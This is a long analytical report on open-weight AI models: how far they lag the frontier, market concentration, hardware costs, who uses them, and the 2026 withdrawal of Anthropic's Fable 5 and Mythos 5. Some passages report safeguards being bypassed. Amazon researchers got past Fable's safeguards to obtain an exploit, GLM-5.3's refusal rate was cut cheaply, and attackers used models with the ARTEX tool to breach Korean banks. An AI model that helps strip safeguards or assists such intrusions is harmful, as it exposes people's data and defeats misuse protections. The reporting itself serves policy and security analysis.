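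A US licensing rule that took effect on 19 November aims to keep Chinese companies from getting large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses this access entirely. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

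If each of Moonshot's major releases came out 64 days behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and no other open model arrived in between, the lag would average about five months and peak at eight with releases every six months. With releases every twelve months, it would average eight months and peak at fourteen.

That forecast is pessimistic because the rule requires licences rather than banning rentals outright, companies may find ways around it, and Moonshot can release smaller updates between its major models. But the forecast also assumes that Moonshot's models would be as good as planned when they came out. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

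Interconnects describes buying answers from a closed model as a way of getting more computing, since the seller's chips produce the training data. Getting into a forbidden service is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. A follower that loses its rented chips will therefore want to copy more from closed models, and would suffer most from losing the chips and access to those models at once.

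### If copying stopped

One way to estimate the effect on the lag is to convert the computing that distillation saves into time. Suppose effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows tenfold a year for both the frontier and its followers. If distillation cuts the computing a follower needs by a factor of s, losing it sets the follower back by 12 × log₁₀ s months. That is 3.6 months if distillation halves the computing needed, and 5.7 months if it cuts it to a third.

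The real effect could well be smaller. Distillation helps mostly with the later stages of training, and followers would keep the transcripts they already have. They could also learn from each other's open models. But the effect would be larger for new skills than for old ones, because followers have no stock of examples for them. It seems a reasonable guess that the lag would grow by two to six months, on top of the four months or so that Epoch AI measures by its lenient method. Most ordinary customers would hardly notice, but the extra time could matter a great deal in hacking.

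In this calculation, the follower loses ground once and then keeps pace. It would keep losing ground if leaders' computing power grew faster than followers', and Epoch AI expects American data centre construction to have roughly that effect over the next few years. Copying would slow the decline but not prevent it.

A leader with close rivals might not gain much by refusing to sell its best model. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from the general public and has seen no attempts to distil either, yet open-weight models reached comparable hacking ability about five months after each. Those models had other models to learn from, including Claude models on general sale and models from Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic also found that a model can gain dangerous skills by training on another model's exchanges that barely mention them.

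A leader far ahead of every other company could keep its model for its own use, and nobody would be selling anything similar for followers to copy. Followers would still have published research, their own ideas and whatever chips they could get. Open-weight models have caught up as quickly as they have partly because closed developers compete with each other, so their past speed could be a poor guide to how quickly they would catch up with a company that had no close competitor.

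## Market data on who makes open-weight models

Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, hosts about three million of them, but only a dozen or so companies train strong base models and publish the weights. Most of those companies are Chinese. Moonshot has the most capable open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen family has the most downloads and derivatives, and DeepSeek has the most traffic.

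This rivalry is probably enough to keep prices down, but it is a less reliable check on exclusive capability because most companies near the frontier are subject to the same government and need the same scarce chips.

### Why so few developers train base models

Nearly all of those three million models are derivatives, which people make by modifying someone else's weights or training them further. Derivatives are much cheaper to train than original models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each weight the model uses. Amazon's Ergo uses 55 billion weights per token. If Amazon trained it on 20 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), training took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 4.6 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At $2 an hour, that would cost $9 million. Fine-tuning the finished model on 4 billion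 tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used to teach its small models to reason, would take 900 chip-hours and cost $1,800.

The $9 million covers only one successful training run. A developer also needs researchers, training data and many experiments, which at MiniMax and Z.ai use far more computing power than the final runs. It soon has to pay for a new model too, because a frontier model loses half its share of revenue on OpenRouter within twelve weeks. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to run short of funding first, possibly before the end of 2026, and the effects to show in their models three to nine months later.

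Developers seldom disclose how much computing power they use, so the size of their original models is a rough substitute. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Hugging Face study, lists the largest open models released in each of the first seven months of 2026. The largest Chinese model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. In five of those months, no original American model reached 130 billion. In the other two, the largest were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion.

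American companies published many other models with over 100 billion weights, but most were adaptations of Chinese ones. The chipmaker AMD uploaded more than 200 models or versions of models in 2026, many tuned to its own chips, but released no original base model of that size.

Counts of derivatives show whose base models people build on. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August figures of 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. Qwen had 2.6 times as many as Meta, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. People were adding roughly 200 Qwen derivatives a day, and Qwen's total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that DeepSeek had only about 6,000 in mid-2025. This is probably because few people have the hardware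 to modify models that large.

The 170,000 derivatives of Qwen count as one producer when assessing the check on monopoly, because their developers would have to switch to another company's base models if Alibaba stopped publishing its own.

### Downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of downloads. It analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Its main comparisons also exclude models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses.

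Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads until late 2022. Then the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, led thousands of hobbyists to publish their own versions, and concentration fell steeply. Concentration began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14 per cent of downloads of models less than a year old, and China's share of those downloads (17.1 per cent) passed that of the United States (15.8 per cent).

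The account with the most downloads in that final year was lmstudio-community, with 16.4 per cent. It repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers and trains no base models of its own. Crediting such downloads to the repackager makes the supply of models look more diverse than it is, because repackagers depend on other developers for new base models. Estimates of download share also depend heavily on the method used. In spring 2026, Hugging Face itself put the Chinese share of a year's downloads at 41 per cent.

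Raw download counts can be hard to interpret. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's statement that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. That is more than Longpre and colleagues counted for all of Hugging Face in five years, so Alibaba's total probably includes many repeat downloads by machines. Qwen does lead, though. In December 2025, it had more downloads than all the other organisations tracked in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* combined. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that Chinese models as a group had overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026.

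Download counts provide almost no information about the models that matter most for the frontier. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1 per cent. A host can also download a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Download counts are therefore better evidence of who supplies researchers, hobbyists and makers of small applications.

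### Traffic, and how concentrated it is

OpenRouter's data covers models that people run. According to Mozilla, eight of the platform's ten most-used models by volume in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78 per cent of all tokens on the platform by the week of 23 November, up from 31 per cent a year earlier.

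The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, measures how concentrated this traffic is. Squaring gives large shares extra weight. Ten firms with 10 per cent each score 1,000, but one firm with 55 per cent and nine with 5 per cent each score 3,250. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated.

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* has the most complete recent shares, for the week beginning 2 November. Each maker's share combines its open and closed models.

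| Maker | Share of requests | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 31.8% | 1,011 |
| OpenAI | 19.3% | 372 |
| Google | 13.6% | 185 |
| Z.ai | 7.4% | 55 |
| Anthropic | 5.8% | 34 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5.7% | 32 |
| Anonymous test models | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mistral | 2.3% | 5 |
| Tencent | 2.3% | 5 |
| All others | 9.2% | 0 to 21 |
| **Index** | | **About 1,700 to 1,730** |

This is equivalent to nearly six equal-sized firms. A month later the market was slightly more concentrated. DeepSeek had 30.6 per cent of requests, OpenAI 21.4 and Google 17.6, according to *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. Those three shares contribute 1,704 to the index, and the article's figures for the other large makers bring the total to between about 1,800 and 1,900. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

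Open-weight traffic on its own is much more concentrated. In the same week, two DeepSeek models processed 42.2 per cent of all tokens. If open-weight models still had about 78 per cent of the total, DeepSeek had 54 per cent of open-weight traffic. Squaring that share gives 2,900 for DeepSeek alone, so the index for open-weight traffic was at least that high, equivalent to fewer than three and a half firms of equal size.

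A government that could make all its country's developers act together would matter more than any one company. The four largest Chinese makers had 43.9 per cent of requests that week, and the four largest American makers had 46.9 per cent. Treating each group as a single firm gives an index of at least 4,100, not far from that of a market with two equal sellers.

But DeepSeek's position is very new. In November 2025, only one of the nine most-used models was Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026). In early September 2026, the most-used model on OpenRouter was Tencent's Hy4 preview. Customers who moved to DeepSeek within weeks could presumably leave just as quickly, so a high index here means less than it would in a market where customers rarely switch.

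Some of the traffic is also a response to free offers. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash processed 12.6 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter in late October, when it was free. By mid-November, after MiniMax had started charging, that had fallen to 3.4 trillion, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜|“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十*.

OpenRouter covers only a small and probably unusual part of the market. Its figures leave out model developers' own services, the large cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps such as ChatGPT. Longpre and colleagues considered its data but decided against using it, partly because it over-represents models that customers cannot get elsewhere. On Vercel, another platform for developers, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

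Share of tokens also differs from share of spending. Closed models still account for nearly three quarters of spending on OpenRouter, leaving little more than a quarter for all open-weight developers combined. DeepSeek's share of revenue must be far below its share of tokens.

### The main producers in late 2026

In the table, token volumes are from OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December, and derivative counts are Hugging Face's.

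| Developer | Country | Notable open-weight models | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | Most traffic: 91 trillion tokens across two versions |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 16 trillion tokens, including its Flash version |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Most capable open-weight model; 5 trillion tokens |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-27B and many other sizes | Most derivatives: over 170,000 |
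| Amazon | US | Ergo | Most capable American one; 2.5 trillion tokens in its first week |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4.6 trillion tokens, offered free |
| Google | US | Gemma 4 | 82,506 derivatives of all Google models |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss | Outside OpenRouter's top ten |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark Open, Llama | About 58,000 derivatives |
| Mistral | France | Mixtral | 2.3 per cent of requests in early November, all models |
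| Public consortium | Switzerland | Apertus | Training data and code also public |

The table leaves out several Chinese developers, including StepFun, which published the full weights of its Step 5 Preview on 15 October. Five Chinese chipmakers had the model running on their hardware the same day, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨164万亿近期首次回落，DeepSeek宕机与上新同步上演*. Running on Chinese hardware may matter as much as the model's ability, because China cannot buy American chips.

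A model like the Swiss one is least exposed to a company changing its plans, because a public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released everything others need to continue the work. But no public project has produced one of the most capable or most widely used models.

Meta has lost the most ground. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) reports that until early 2025, the best open-weight model was almost always a Llama. Meta still publishes weights, as it did with Muse Spark Open, but it also sells access to models such as Muse Ember, a small model released in November. Hugging Face recorded 227 million downloads of Meta's models in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's.

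Several companies in the table keep their best models closed, including OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra and Google with Gemini 4. Alibaba, the most prolific open developer, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported. Counting open-weight producers can therefore overstate how many are willing to release a model close to the frontier. As of late 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Amazon are the clearest examples of companies that are willing.

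### Rival producers or a new dependence

Some readers of this data see dependence on Chinese open models replacing dependence on American ones. Three American companies once supplied most of the open models people downloaded, and The Decoder describes how quickly that lead passed to China. American companies now base many of their own large open models on Chinese models.

Depending on DeepSeek is still quite different from depending on a closed developer. DeepSeek's chat service and the interfaces to two of its main models failed for nearly five hours on 15 October, which DoNews counts as the company's 44th service problem of the year. A customer using published weights can switch to another host, and OpenRouter's list of hosts grew from 78 to 131 in a year. In August, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, according to Mozilla, but other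 hosts are free to sell the same published weights for less. Users do depend on DeepSeek for its next model, but they can turn to Z.ai, Moonshot and others for new models. A handful of rivals therefore does seem to be enough to limit market power.

Whether anyone gains exclusive capability depends less on the number of open-weight producers than on whether they would all stop at once. If three developers each had a one in five chance of ceasing to publish next year, and decided independently, the chance of losing all three would be under 1 per cent. Chinese developers are not independent, because a single order from Beijing or a tighter American chip rule could affect all of them. They also build openly on each other's methods. Lambert considers this one of their great strengths, but it means each would progress more slowly if the others stopped sharing.

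By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the models already released would remain available, but future open-weight models might trail the frontier by about six months instead of three. That estimate relies heavily on Amazon, which published Ergo's weights only on 1 December.

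Interconnects predicts that if the United States banned open models above some computing threshold, another government would eventually train and release one, because training a model near but not at the frontier costs little compared with running one for many customers. The same reasoning might apply if companies chose to stop publishing. Interconnects also expects American open models to begin regaining ground in early 2027. A replacement that takes a year to organise would still help customers worried about prices, but it could come too late to stop someone from using an exclusive capability.

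## Usage data and surveys on who gains from open weights

Companies with engineers and rented computing power seem to have gained the most from open-weight models so far, through lower prices and a second source of supply. Governments that have their own chips can also gain independence. Individuals can run models at home that are about a year behind the frontier, or use better ones through a hosting service. Criminals have gained a cheap tool that works against badly defended targets.

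The evidence is much better on who uses open models than on who gains power from them. A user gains power if the model lets them turn down a supplier's terms or do something others could otherwise prevent. A developer who tries Qwen for an afternoon counts as a user in a survey but gains hardly any power. A company that has never run an open model may still get a discount from a closed developer by threatening to switch, and that discount would not appear in any usage statistic.

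### The hardware

The memory a model needs for its weights, in gigabytes, is the number of weights in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, so at 4 bits each it needs about 1,400 gigabytes. The table compares it with some smaller open-weight models, all at 4 bits, and assumes that a data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and an expensive gaming card has 32.

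| Model | Weights | Memory for weights | Data-centre chips | Gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 561 billion | 281 GB | 4 | 9 |
| Inkling | 952 billion | 476 GB | 6 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | 44 |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Large models usually use only a small part of their weights for each token. That saves computation but not memory, since the next token may need different weights.

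At $2 an hour each, 18 chips cost about $315,000 a year. A medium-sized company could afford that, but would waste most of the money unless it kept the chips as busy as a host with thousands of customers can.

Models that people can run at home lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for one consumer graphics card match the frontier within about a year. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, and home models follow the same path, a one-year lag means the leader can handle tasks about ten times as long. In a more recent comparison by Mozilla, from September 2026, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below.

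Someone with a good gaming computer can have a private model that nobody can take away and that is good enough for many everyday purposes. It would be little help in competing with anyone who has the leading model.

### What developers reported

In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. Half used both, 29 per cent used only open models and 21 per cent used only closed ones.

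Open models were less likely to reach production, meaning use in a finished product or system. Of the developers using open models, 51 per cent ran them in production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. The gap is smaller as a share of all the developers, because more of them used open models. Multiplying the rates of use and production gives about 40 per cent of them with an open model in production and 45 per cent with a closed one.

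The difference comes mainly from larger companies. Among 954 professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54 per cent in businesses with up to 50 employees to 73 per cent in those with over 1,000. For open models it stayed between 53 and 57 per cent, so small businesses got open models into production about as often as closed ones.

The survey also asked about difficulties with open models, and 1,411 developers answered:

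- 27 per cent named infrastructure or computing costs.
- 26 per cent named security, privacy or compliance.
- 24 per cent named maintenance and updates.
- 23 per cent named the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling.
- 17 per cent said the models did not perform well enough.

According to Mozilla, developers who had stopped using open models named operational problems more often than current users did, but the two groups differed little in how often they named cost or compliance. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, lists integration, maintenance and operational complexity as the reasons developers stopped.

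SlashData concludes that the problem is more with the software and services around open models than with the models themselves. It argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would do better with open models than small companies do, and they don't. The argument is reasonable, but the pattern has another possible explanation. Closed developers sell large companies what their lawyers ask for, including security certificates and promises not to keep data, which could raise the rate for closed models even if nothing is wrong with the open ones. The answers about difficulties don't settle the question either, because respondents could choose from several complaints about operations but only one about performance.

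The half of developers who use both open and closed models matter more for bargaining power than the 79 per cent. They already know how to work with an alternative, so a threat to leave is believable. But the survey did not establish whether they use both for the same work. A company that drafts contracts with Claude and sorts email with Qwen may have no alternative to Claude for the contracts.

### Savings that buyers did not take

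*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that buyers mostly did not switch to open models that were better and cheaper. If they had, open weights would have held prices down about as well as the theory of price ceilings predicts. The study combines OpenRouter's prices and traffic from May to September 2025 with benchmark scores. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones, yet they handled about 80 per cent of tokens and took about 96 per cent of revenue.

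An open Qwen model scored 75 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67 per cent and cost $2.00, but people used it far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that open models got 63 to 88 per cent less use than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores.

They then calculated what buyers could have saved:

1. For each week from June to August 2025, take every closed model in use on OpenRouter.
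2. Look for an open model that cost less and scored higher on a benchmark.
3. If there is one, move all of the closed model's traffic to it and count the difference in cost.

The savings were 57 to 80 per cent of the platform's revenue, depending on the benchmark and on how the open model was chosen when several were suitable. Applying the median of 70.6 per cent to a worldwide market of $35.1 billion gives $24.8 billion in unrealised savings for 2025.

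That figure is very rough. OpenRouter had about 1 per cent of the market at most, and its customers may be unusual. The calculation also assumes that a model with a higher benchmark score is better for the buyer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so some of those buyers were probably right to stay with closed models. According to ITPro, Nagle suggests that buyers also stay because their teams have built their work around how one model behaves, and because companies trust familiar brands and think them safer.

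Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models did not exist, their users would have had to pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more, because closed developers also sell small, cheap models. This suggests that competition among closed developers already supplied much of the benefit. But the estimate assumes that the prices of closed models would stay the same. If open models were keeping those prices down, as Nagle and Yue think likely, everyone would pay more without them, including people who had never used an open model.

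Open-weight models' share of spending on OpenRouter has since grown from about 4 per cent in the study to just over a quarter by November 2026. Their share of tokens is much larger, partly because they handle much of the work of coding assistants and other agents, which use many tokens per task (Business Standard, 2026). Open weights seem to restrain prices, but with a delay of a year or more because customers are slow to switch.

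### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

Two US House committees investigating Chinese open-weight models obtained documents and briefings from three American companies. Their report gives unusually concrete detail about how such companies use the models.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

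**DoorDash**, the food delivery company, had tried models from at least six Chinese developers and put 25 model families into more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs per family. Total spending on the 25 could therefore have been as little as $125,000. DoorDash said that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately.

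Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

DoorDash's estimate of its switching time is the most direct evidence about a supplier's power in any of the three cases, because a supplier has less power over a customer that can leave quickly. However, DoorDash had a reason to make leaving sound easy, since it was answering politicians who disapproved of its choice.

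Anysphere probably gained the most. Its coding tool, Cursor, competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, and Anthropic also sells the models that such tools need. Anysphere adapted Moonshot's weights into its own flagship model, so it didn't have to pay for a base model or ask a rival for one.

The committees conclude nearly the opposite, that American companies are becoming dependent on China. They are right that the use is hard to trace. Airbnb and DoorDash had no agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) notes that spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use the models. But without agreements or payments, the Chinese developers also cannot cancel a contract or raise the companies' bills.

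A developer keeps influence over how the model behaves. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner argue that a company adopting a model also adopts the priorities of whoever trained it. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company has to find a flaw like that before it can retrain the model to remove it.

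The committees chose these three companies because they used Chinese models, and call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". These examples show what a capable technology company can do with open weights, but not how many companies do it or how a small firm without comparable engineers would manage.

### What hosts and cloud companies keep

Open weights can be free to download, but customers still have to pay someone to run them. Nagle and Yue found that in summer 2025 the usage-weighted average price was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, a customer who switched to an open model and needed the same number of tokens would have saved $1.63 per million tokens and paid the host $0.23.

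Competition keeps hosts from charging much more. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Extra sellers don't lower prices if they all need the developer's permission. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and popular models may attract more hosts for other reasons.

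The hosts spend much of their revenue on chips, power and rented space. Interconnects expects the companies that build on open models to earn more in total than the leading closed laboratories, but expects that money to be spread across many firms. That would help limit market power, provided no single firm controls something all the others need.

Marketplaces and cloud companies could come to hold such a position. OpenRouter charged 5.5 per cent on the credits customers bought and, unless customers chose otherwise, decided which host got each request, mostly by price. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it. A host or cloud company can also watch what its customers do and refuse to serve them, as a closed developer can, but it cannot withdraw the model from everyone.

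### Governments and their armed forces

Governments that cannot send their data abroad have difficulty using closed models. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads. A ministry in one of them can run an open-weight model in its own building without negotiating with a foreign developer.

Some governments also adapt foreign weights into national models. In November 2025, AI Singapore, a state-backed programme, released a version of its language model for Southeast Asia built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore got a strong model for the region's languages at a fraction of the cost of training one from scratch, but it still relies on other developers for the next base model.

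Military use is harder to document because armed forces rarely describe it, and their tenders show what they wanted to buy but not whether it worked. According to IANS, the House committees found a July 2026 tender that required DeepSeek for a Chinese army cyber training facility. Another Chinese military project called for models from four domestic developers to run on a network cut off from the internet.

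China's army might have got those models anyway, since the government can pressure domestic companies whether or not they publish their weights. Publication makes more difference when the developer is foreign. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama into a tool for military intelligence. An authoritarian government with no AI industry would gain even more, because it could use a strong model for surveillance or propaganda and no developer could refuse it access or monitor its use.

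Spies also use open-weight models, usually alongside other tools. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an espionage group that attacked several high-value targets with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The security company Deepwatch reports that suspected Chinese state operators attacked government systems and other targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, using DeepSeek V4-Pro to plan and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so these operators could evidently get closed tools when they wanted them, which makes open weights more a convenience than a necessity for such groups.

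### Language projects and small organisations

Mozilla's report opens with three projects that are outside any company's business plan. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, for which there is almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. The third project is Switzerland's fully public national model.

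The farmers need a model that works offline, which no company has a reason to sell them. They don't need a frontier model and lose nothing if a rival has a better one, so it hardly matters to users like them if open-weight models are a year or two behind the frontier.

These projects are weaker evidence for open weights at the frontier. The Swiss consortium trained its own model, and the Māori broadcaster builds its own under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Those communities gain power partly by restricting what others may do with their data. Mozilla also campaigns for open technology and picked projects that succeeded. The projects show that small organisations can control useful AI, but some of them would carry on much as before if every large open-weight model disappeared.

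### The South Korean bank breaches

*South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that hacks at seven or more South Korean financial companies exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. News of the attacks emerged on 30 September 2026. Shinhan Bank counted about 25,000 customers whose names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits the attacker obtained. KB Kookmin Bank counted 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89.

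The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese program that looks for weaknesses in networks and tests them on its own. ARTEX needs a language model to direct it, and according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, the attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a small, cheap open-weight model. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions.

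CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money and may have worked alone. In one session, someone asked for help writing a security researcher's résumé, first giving a birth date that would make them 19 and then an age of 26. Police have not identified the attacker or established whether an organised group was involved.

If the attacker was one young person, the case supports President Lee Jae Myung's remark that AI now lets people without special skills hack with ease. It is weaker evidence about open weights, because the attacker had access to at least one closed model and may have used V4.1-Flash through DeepSeek's own service, in which case publishing the weights made no difference. But someone who has the weights can remove their safeguards cheaply. The House report describes cutting GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for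 an estimated $4,400.

The banks' defences were also a major factor. The head of South Korea's financial regulator admitted that the response had been inadequate even in some very basic areas. A model behind the frontier was good enough because the targets were weak, much as tests on simulated networks had suggested.

The damage went beyond the stolen data. Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell 3 per cent in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion. Deposits also move for other reasons, so the attacks may not explain the whole drop. Still, an attacker can evidently do a lot of harm without gaining lasting power over the banks, let alone over the leading AI companies.

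The banks responded by hiring specialists and buying AI tools to test their own systems. Rules that separate their internal networks from the outside had made it hard to use external AI services for this, and regulators had been discussing since June whether to relax those rules. An open-weight model can run inside a separated network, so banks with enough chips and staff could use one for defence without sending any data out.

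## Case reports of users cut off from closed models

Since 2024, several groups of customers have lost access to a closed model at short notice because its developer or a government decided they should not have it. Most of them could move to another closed model. Open-weight models are a useful backup, but mainly for customers who could lose all their closed suppliers at once.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disappeared

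On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which had strict safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners who defend computer systems could use it.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and even to the company's foreign employees. Outlook Business reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, Americans included. By then, Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. Older Claude models stayed on sale.

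The letter gave no detailed reason. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have got past Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns.

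The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order did not keep this ability from foreigners, who could download Kimi. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

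Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government plausibly had the authority to issue it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expresses more doubt, because the rules on foreigners inside the United States cover the "release" of a technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or code. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but negotiation ended the controls a week later.

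*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The company also added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it blocks harmless programming requests more often too.

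For a few days in late June, the US government chose who could use what was probably the strongest hacking model available. Some early users of Mythos kept their access throughout, Outlook Business reports, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access that Anthropic had already offered it. No open-weight model could replace Mythos 5 during the 18-day exclusion. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched it in AISI's tests, but Moonshot did not publish its weights until 4 November. If the controls had lasted until then, the release of those weights would have ended the exclusive access to this level of capability.

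Open-weight models may have helped to shorten the cutoff. Shortly before the controls ended, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that a Chinese open-weight model was now as good as the American models still on sale, and that the United States could not risk slowing its companies down. Chen and Soni, who reported the remark for Reuters, also quote technology executives who feared that unpredictable regulation would make the country lose its lead. A government has more to lose by withdrawing a closed model if customers can turn to a foreign open one. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, since the Commerce Department said it ended the controls because Anthropic had made the promises it wanted.

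### What customers used instead

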